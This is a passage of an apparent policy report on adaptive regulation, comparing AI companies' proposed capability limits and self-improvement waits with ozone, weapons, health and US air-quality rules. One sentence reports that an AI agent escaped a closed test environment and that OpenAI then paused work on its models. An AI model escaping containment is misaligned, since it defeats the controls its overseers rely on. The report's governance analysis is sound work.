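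Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Preparation helps everyone, but the company that slows down or keeps staff in reserve bears the expense. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because publicly stating what would trigger a response limits their choices later. In experiments that imitate climate negotiations, players stopped contributing enough to avoid a disaster when they didn't know the danger threshold, even though they preferred to cooperate. AI developers are similarly unsure about the thresholds and about each other's intentions.

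The clauses about rivals are a partial response, since each company at least announces how it would react to the others. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy at the time he describes allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without such safeguards. This is a form of coordination, but it relaxes a commitment and does not limit the damage.

His alternative is a public register of plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file a plan for each, including what would trigger it and the resources they had set aside. The public authority running the register would look for gaps and conflicts. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing resources, and those that failed to act on their own triggers could lose a deposit. The authority would update the scenarios after exercises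 and real incidents.

The proposal borrows from other fields, including governments' duty to report outbreaks under the International Health Regulations. Mengesha thinks openness might improve coordination considerably even without binding commitments. That may be too hopeful, as governments have still reported outbreaks late under the health regulations. The deposits seem more promising, but a legislature would have to create a register with deposits and rewards.

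### Limits that move over time

In November 2026 the leaders of both companies proposed limits for the whole industry that would change as safety methods improved. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Constantin (2026) describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

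Any such limit needs a measure that the companies accept. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier as OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

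perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N).

Researchers usually work with the exponent, which they call the loss. A lower score is better on both scales.

Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model as algorithms improve. When those improvements affect the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, they lower perplexity. In a reaction collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

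In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures.

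OpenAI's models support the first objection. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar perplexity, although they came almost three years apart. A cap set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

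Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a cap would not affect. He compared reasoning models with public weights that were built on base models of equal perplexity. Their capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores among all reasoning models with public weights (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the result applied to the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since a cap would lead companies to put more effort into everything it did not cover.

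A company could game the measure without being dishonest, because models read text in tokens and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's system divides a passage into 25 tokens and its model gives each a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another company's system divides the same passage into 50 tokens and its model gives each a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. The models predicted the passage equally well, because both gave the whole passage the same probability (16²⁵ equals 4⁵⁰). Measuring per character would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

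These weaknesses count heavily against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI did not clearly propose that. According to Kaplan, Pachocki suggested common limits based on loss "and other measurements". A combination of loss, capability tests and monitoring results would be harder to game, but it would also be harder to agree on because each extra measure would give companies something else to dispute.

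Altman and Brockman do not say who would decide when a limit should move, where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. By contrast, in an essay published the same day and summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei proposed a law under which a qualified agency could stop a training run if a model's capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. He prefers this to a cap on computation because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

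Amodei also wants the law to include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has already adopted a version of this, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At present this wait matters little, since it would lengthen a 180-day development cycle by only about 8 per cent. If AI later shortened the work to 14 days, the same wait would double the cycle. However fast the work became, no company could go through more than 26 generations in a year. The limit would therefore become stricter as development sped up, without anyone having to change the number. Its weak point is the definition of a new model, because a company could avoid the wait by improving an existing model in many small steps.

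In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a wait almost twenty times as long. Companies would automate AI research using only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. In another of their options, the government would set minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for published safety research, and adjust them as it measured the models' capabilities. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check compliance.

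Companies also need a reason to obey a limit when a rival may not. OpenAI says that it paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". A shared limit would reduce that disadvantage for a careful company, but it would also increase what a less careful one could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Amodei's agency could deal with this by refusing permission to train, but OpenAI's plan, Parekh notes, has no enforcement and no role for government. Without a law, Anthropic's wait binds only Anthropic, which can shorten it at any time.

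## The cases compared with wider evidence on revising rules

The chemical and biological conventions have separate rows in this table, as do the two nuclear treaties, because their rules change in very different ways.

| Case | Fixed | Can change | Who decides | Voting rule | From new evidence to a rule in force | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Aim; list of substances, unless amended | Size and timing of cuts | All parties | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority of both country groups | About 2 years for the faster CFC phase-out | Mostly tighter |
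| Chemical weapons | Ban by purpose | Lists for inspectors | Executive Council, or all parties after an objection | No objection, or two-thirds | 27 months after the Salisbury attack | Tighter |
| Biological weapons | Ban by purpose | Shared interpretations, new bodies | All parties | Consensus | Science body requested in 2022 and still missing | Little change |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two classes of state, by a 1967 cutoff | Inspection methods | IAEA Board, then each state | Any state may decline | About 6 years to a model text | Tighter where states accept |
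| New START | Limits and term | Technical procedures, one extension | Two governments | Both must agree | Never, for Russia's nuclear-powered weapons | Lapsed |
| Health regulations | Broad definition of disease | The text itself | World Health Assembly | Binds states that do not object | Over 5½ years after COVID-19 appeared | Modestly tighter |
| EU AI Act | Aim and main duties | Compute threshold | European Commission | Parliament or Council can block | No change yet | Threshold unchanged, other duties delayed |
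| US frontier AI laws | Threshold in statute | Anything, by a new law | State legislatures | Ordinary legislation | No change yet | A pending bill would tighten |
| Company policies | Nothing | Everything | The company | Internal approval | No minimum; Anthropic made 8 revisions in 21 months | Mixed, with main promises looser |

### The differences that seem to matter

The ozone and chemical weapons treaties responded faster than the other treaties to a new finding or event. In both, the aim is set out in text that is slow or nearly impossible to amend, while the figures and lists that officials use can change without ratification. This arrangement doesn't guarantee that anyone will update them. The AI Act separates its aim from its compute threshold in much the same way, yet the Commission has apparently not changed the threshold.

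The Commission can change the threshold and has a set of expert reports on how to do it, but it has no deadline for deciding. California's Department of Technology has a yearly deadline but can't make changes itself. The ozone treaty combines the power to change its rules with expert assessments and a schedule, and it is the only one of the seven cases that clearly has full planned adaptation.

Rules tend to change slowly where a single government has a veto. One government can block the whole package on biological weapons, and either the United States or Russia could end New START by withholding consent. The ozone and chemical treaties let a large majority decide if consensus fails, which probably makes consensus easier to reach. However, governments may accept majority voting only where they have less to lose.

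Almost nothing in the seven cases makes a rule harder to loosen than to tighten. The parties to the ozone treaty can relax a limit by the same procedure they use to cut it, and the Commission can move its threshold either way. The cases therefore can't test rules that are easy to tighten and slow to loosen, the design that did best in the earlier cost comparison.

Most of these rules stay as they are if nobody acts. That gives them some protection from lobbyists, but it lets drift build up and can preserve a rule that has become too strict. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, describes one such rule. Regulators required extra metal in cast parts because nobody was sure how reliable castings were, and the requirement remains even though engineers now understand casting well. By contrast, inaction ended New START, and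 amendments to the health regulations take effect for every state that does not object.

### Thirty-two attempts to revise American rules

American domestic regulation offers more examples. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told federal agencies to review their existing rules. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined the results of such efforts and looked for programmes that regularly updated their rules as knowledge improved.

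The sample contained 32 initiatives. Eleven came from a summary of what agencies reported after Bush's 1992 order, which led to the only presidential review with a public record of results. Administrative lawyers, agency staff and others suggested twelve more when asked, and the other nine were government-wide measures. Most of the agency programmes dealt with the environment, health or safety.

McCray and colleagues first checked whether the agency had carried out each initiative and whether it involved changes to the substance of rules, beyond minor matters of reporting or procedure. More than half of the 32 initiatives failed one or both tests. Six of these were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any of the six review cycles had taken place. They also could not confirm that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had gone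 ahead with a plan to ask the public regularly for its "worst three" rules.

The remaining programmes then counted as planned adaptation only if they had both a commitment to a review and an organised search for evidence. A few were "changing without learning", because the agency altered or scrapped rules without any concerted attempt to find out what they were achieving. Several others were "learning without changing". The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but the staff McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no case where the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

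Both labels fit parts of the AI Act. The Commission's handling of the compute threshold has so far been learning without changing. The delay to the high-risk rules was closer to changing without learning, because lawmakers had a practical reason for it but no new evidence about the risk.

Five programmes passed both tests.

| Programme | Who gathers the evidence | Who changes the rule |
|---|---|---|
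| Air quality standards | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scientists, checked by outside experts | The head of the EPA |
| Aviation safety | National Transportation Safety Board | FAA |
| Medicines already on sale | Food and Drug Administration, from reports of side effects | The same agency |
| Human nutrition | Panels of the National Academies | Agencies that set food labels and guidance |
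| Animal nutrition | Panels of the National Academies | State governments that regulate feed |

The aviation programme has no review date. It plans by keeping investigators ready to go to any civil air accident, find the cause and recommend a remedy. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The board has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of them.

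The medicines programme was much weaker because a busy doctor had to suspect that a drug had caused the patient's problem, doubt their own choice of treatment, and file a report. After the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have serious side effects, the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2006 that regulators review all the evidence on each new drug five years after its launch.

McCray and colleagues observe that outsiders, often Congress, imposed these systems on the agencies. Officials had understandable reasons to resist. Companies are less willing to obey a rule that may soon disappear, reversing a rule can look like weakness, and re-examining old rules takes money from writing new ones. More surprisingly, the groups that contest new rules rarely ask for old ones to be reopened. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies would rather live with a poor rule than a changing one, and that public-interest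 groups expect to be outspent if they have to contest the same rule repeatedly. In a later talk, summarised by IRGC, Oye added that firms fear revision would only tighten the rules, while regulators fear it would increase demands for deregulation.

The survey is good evidence that a promised review often has no result unless someone outside the agency can insist on it. It is weaker evidence about how rare planned adaptation is, because the 32 initiatives were not a random sample and a review may have happened without leaving a record. The five programmes qualified because of how they were designed, so the survey can't show that their rules are better than others.

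### Fine particles, the survey's best case

The most developed of the five programmes, and the most valuable in money terms, covers airborne particles, which contribute to heart attacks and asthma. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean air rules produced about three-quarters of the measured benefits of US federal regulation, and that particle controls produced about 90 per cent of that share. Together, these figures imply that particle controls produced roughly two-thirds of the total.

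In 1977, Congress required the EPA to review each national air standard every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, checks their summary. Other EPA officials then recommend whether to change the standard, and the head of the agency decides. For particle pollution, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews, so the agency did not have to rely on whatever studies happened to appear.

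The dates and limits below come from EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*. The limits are health standards for the annual average, in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Decision | Particles covered | Annual limit | Years since the last decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1971 | All suspended particles | 75 | |
| July 1987 | Up to 10 micrometres wide | 50 | 16 |
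| July 1997 | Up to 2.5 micrometres, added to the above | 15 | 10 |
| October 2006 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 15, with a stricter daily limit | 9 |
| January 2013 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 12 | 6 |
| December 2020 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 12 | 8 |
| March 2024 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 9 | 3 |

The reviews changed both the limit and what the EPA measured. Early rules dealt with visible smoke, but studies later linked the worst health effects to much smaller particles. If the law had fixed the measure as well as the aim, the EPA could have kept tightening limits on the wrong particles. The compute threshold has a similar weakness, because even a better-chosen number would leave out the computation that a model uses after training.

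None of the scheduled reviews met the five-year deadline, and lawsuits forced the EPA to start several reviews of air standards. The only quick revision, in 2024, came outside the schedule.

That revision began with a change of president. The first Trump administration completed a scheduled review in 2020 and kept the limit at 12. The Biden administration reopened the question in 2021 and published a supplement to the scientific assessment in 2022, covering studies that came out too late for the original. The advisory committee agreed unanimously that 12 was inadequate, according to Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*. Most members favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority between 10 and 11. The new limit of 9 therefore had scientific support, though the decision to review the limit again so soon was political.

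Industry groups and a coalition of states sued. In November 2025 the EPA, by then under the second Trump administration, joined them and asked the court to strike down its own rule. The agency could have proposed a weaker limit, published its reasons and taken public comments, as it had to do when it tightened the limit. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes the request as part of a broader effort to avoid that process.

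The court unanimously refused on 26 June 2026. It held that the law requires a "thorough review" only for the five-year cycle, because demanding one for every extra revision would keep the EPA from responding promptly to new science. It also confirmed that the agency may not weigh costs when it sets or revises a health standard.

Business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026) argues that the ruling lets administrations of both parties "upend regulatory regimes in all fifty States" without fully understanding the science. The Chamber's concern is reasonable, because a future administration could also use a short review to loosen a standard. But it would still have to justify the change on health grounds and defend it in court.

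A standard has little effect until the EPA identifies the areas that fail to meet it, because only then must states plan how to clean up their air. The EPA missed its deadline for this in early 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports that a federal court in California has ordered the agency to finish by 6 February 2027. According to Jones, the EPA began the process in October but said it did not think anyone should implement the standard. The standard was still in force in mid-November. If the EPA meets the court's date, almost three years will have passed between the new limit and the first step towards enforcing it.

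### Who chooses the experts

The air programme separates the people who assess the evidence from the official who sets the limit, but that official also appoints the outside experts. Biden's EPA dismissed the advisory committee in 2021 and named seven members, two of whom had served on the old committee, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. Trump dismissed the whole committee in 2025, as the Union of Concerned Scientists reports. The EPA did not name replacements until March 2026.

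In *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026), EPA promised "rigorous, independent, evidence-based" advice. The seven members it named include employees of a steel company and of a maker of carbon black, a fine soot used in tyres, as well as two state regulators. Reilly and Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*, note that none is an academic researcher, though academics usually make up most of the committee. People from industry and state agencies can know the subject well, but if each new administration replaces the whole panel, its advice will carry less weight with the other side.

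Distrust of the reviewers has also weakened the deadline. Reviews are overdue for the other five pollutants with national standards, including carbon monoxide, last reviewed in 2011. Environmental groups used to sue the EPA over such delays. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's survey of the litigation, finds that these groups have stopped suing because they fear the result of a review under the present administration. A review clause that relies on lawsuits works only when someone able to sue expects to gain from the review.

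Congress could also lengthen the review cycle. A House committee voted 27 to 23 for the CLEAR Act in January 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Carter’s CLEAR Act advances to full House for action*. The bill would require reviews every ten years instead of five and let the EPA consider whether a standard is attainable, according to BillTrack50's summary. Ten years is closer to the agency's actual pace, but the longer deadline might lead to longer delays.

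The US fuel economy rules are another example of a scheduled review whose conclusion changed after an election. The government set targets in 2012 for cars sold up to 2025 and promised to re-examine the later ones. In January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, the EPA concluded that its matching emissions standards should stay. In April 2018, under President Trump, it concluded that they were too strict. Oil prices had fallen well below the 2012 forecasts, so there was a real economic question to review, but most of the fall came before the first decision.

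The Clean Air Act has a provision that the seven cases lack. If the EPA relaxes a health standard, areas that had not yet met the old standard must keep controls at least as strict as before. Polluters in those areas therefore get less immediate relief from a weaker standard, so they have less to gain by lobbying for one.

### Treaties that governments renegotiate

Investment treaties deal with a much less dangerous subject than weapons, but there are enough of them to count how often governments revise them. Governments have signed almost 3,000 two-country treaties that protect foreign investors, usually with an initial term of ten years, after which either side can leave or seek new terms. By 2010 they had renegotiated 177. About 60 per cent of those renegotiations produced a new treaty, and the rest amended the old one.

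Governments rarely reopen these treaties. A year-by-year record of 2,043 of them from 1962 to 2010 shows renegotiations in about 0.6 per cent of treaty-years. Governments that had faced more legal claims from investors were more likely to renegotiate, even after allowing for many other political and economic influences. The likely reason is that officials often signed without understanding what the vague terms would mean in practice, and learned this when an investor sued.

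Experience led Canada and India to seek more room to regulate, while it led China, whose companies were investing more abroad, to agree to stronger protection for investors. This supports Koremenos's argument that states learn by living under an agreement. It also suggests that the right to renegotiate has little effect until something goes wrong, which may be too late for a catastrophic risk. Each of these treaties has only two parties, so they provide little evidence about renegotiation among nearly 200 parties.

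### Laws that expire

A fixed term forces legislators to reconsider a law, or at least to notice that it is expiring. Granger Morgan, an engineer who spoke at the conference, called these "sunset" dates a powerful tool against outdated rules, citing US tax breaks for wind and solar power. According to IRGC, he also warned that adaptive systems are often weakest at producing the research needed for a new decision.

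The wind credit shows the harm a deadline can do without such research. Congress let the credit lapse three times between 1999 and 2003 before renewing it, and new installations fell by more than 70 per cent in each of the following years. Developers stopped building because they couldn't tell whether the credit would return, not because anyone had discovered anything new about wind power.

This example covers only one subsidy, and an expired subsidy is easy to restore, whereas a safety rule that lapses for a year could allow irreversible harm. The example still supports letting a rule continue while legislators decide whether to renew it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995.

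### Adaptive governance for AI

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes an adaptive system for government bodies that use AI. Officials would track what models can do, sort each use by its risk, and agree in advance on "if-then" triggers for stricter controls when certain abilities or incidents appear. They would also layer several safeguards, redesign the work around the system, and review all of this every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that the proposal has not been tested empirically.

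AI companies have used if-then triggers, and OpenAI paused some training within days when one of its models reached a threshold. Neither the EU's adjustable threshold nor California's yearly review has led to a new figure yet. Most of the more ambitious ideas are still proposals, including a public register of emergency plans, industry-wide limits that change with the models' abilities, and state caps on the computing power used for AI research. Nobody has yet shown how well a trigger works when an outside authority sets it and the company cannot rewrite it.

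Medicine has come closer to testing this kind of system. Under the European Medicines Agency's "adaptive pathways", regulators first approve a drug for the patients likely to benefit most, then widen the approval as evidence comes in. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group of users first. That would help with dangers that appear in use, but not with a model that can already cause harm inside the company during training.

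### Limits of the comparison

The seven cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. Five yes-or-no differences can combine in 32 ways, and the opening table has nine rows. The cases were also chosen because they contrast with each other, so they do not represent institutions in general.

New START had two members, while the ozone treaty has 198. Governments could replace most CFCs at a modest cost, but a government that accepts tighter limits on its nuclear weapons may feel less safe. These differences in membership and stakes, rather than voting rules, could explain much of the difference in how quickly the rules were revised. The AI cases are also very recent, and a threshold that has stayed the same for two years may still change several times over a decade.

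Even the times in the table do not measure quite the same thing, because the ozone figure starts with a scientific report, the chemical one with a crime and the health one with a pandemic. A slow reaction to a disaster may include years in which scientists had already warned of it.

The American evidence avoids some of these problems because one country's agencies work under similar laws. But Congress can order an agency to review its rules, and no similar body has that power over national governments. A treaty's designers therefore have to persuade governments to accept a duty to review at the start, when governments know least about how much it will burden them.

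### A threshold for a new technology

Suppose a legislature wants to control desktop DNA printers because someone might use one to make a dangerous virus without going through a supplier that checks its customers. It requires a licence for printers that can make strands above a certain length.

Legislators start with 1,000 letters, since longer strands make the work much easier. They expect better methods of joining short strands to halve the length that a given team needs every two years. If officials review the limit every T years and take d years to put a new figure into force, the evidence behind the current figure can be up to T + d years old. By then the limit is too loose by a factor of

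2^((T + d)/2).

At the pace of the ozone treaty, with a review every four years and two more years to act, the factor reaches eight. A team with a 125-letter machine could then do what once required 1,000 letters. If legislators will tolerate a factor of two, the review interval plus the time to act (T + d) can be no more than two years. They could review the limit every year and allow one year to act, but a review every two years would leave no time to act.

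| Step | Choice | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The law covers any virus that could cause an epidemic, with no list | A maker escapes the law because a virus is new |
| Measure | Longest strand the machine prints reliably, which the maker tests before sale | Owners can easily upgrade a 999-letter machine |
| Evidence | An independent laboratory tries every year to build a harmless test virus with unlicensed machines | The laboratory loses its funding or reports after the decision |
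| Power | A licensing agency changes the number, and the legislature has three months to block it | One company or legislator can hold up a change |
| Timetable | A review every year and a new number within another year | The evidence behind the number is over two years old |
| Inaction | The laboratory's recommended number takes effect if the agency misses its deadline | The old number stays after a missed deadline |
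| Loosening | The agency publishes evidence of lower risk and waits an extra year | The limit rises without that evidence |

The choice of what happens when officials don't act is the most debatable, because it gives unelected scientists the power to change a law. Legislators could restrict this power by letting the automatic change cut the limit by no more than half. They could also allow the change only to lower the limit, so that an agency under pressure can't loosen it by deliberately missing a deadline.

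The laboratory's independence then depends on its board. If the board has seven members and one seat opens each year, a president can appoint a majority of four in one term. If it has nine members serving nine years each, a president fills only four of the nine seats in one term. A president who served a second term would still appoint a majority, but the board would never be empty the way the EPA's committee was for about a year.

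Suppose the laboratory builds its test virus in the first year with machines rated at 600 letters. It recommends a limit of 500, the agency agrees, and the new limit takes effect by the end of the second year. That is a success even if the makers complain. But if for several years running the laboratory cannot build the virus with any machine rated below 2,000 letters, the limit of 1,000 is probably too strict, and hospitals and universities are paying for licences that protect nobody. Keeping that limit would then be a failure too, and the agency should have to explain why it has not started the slower procedure for raising it.
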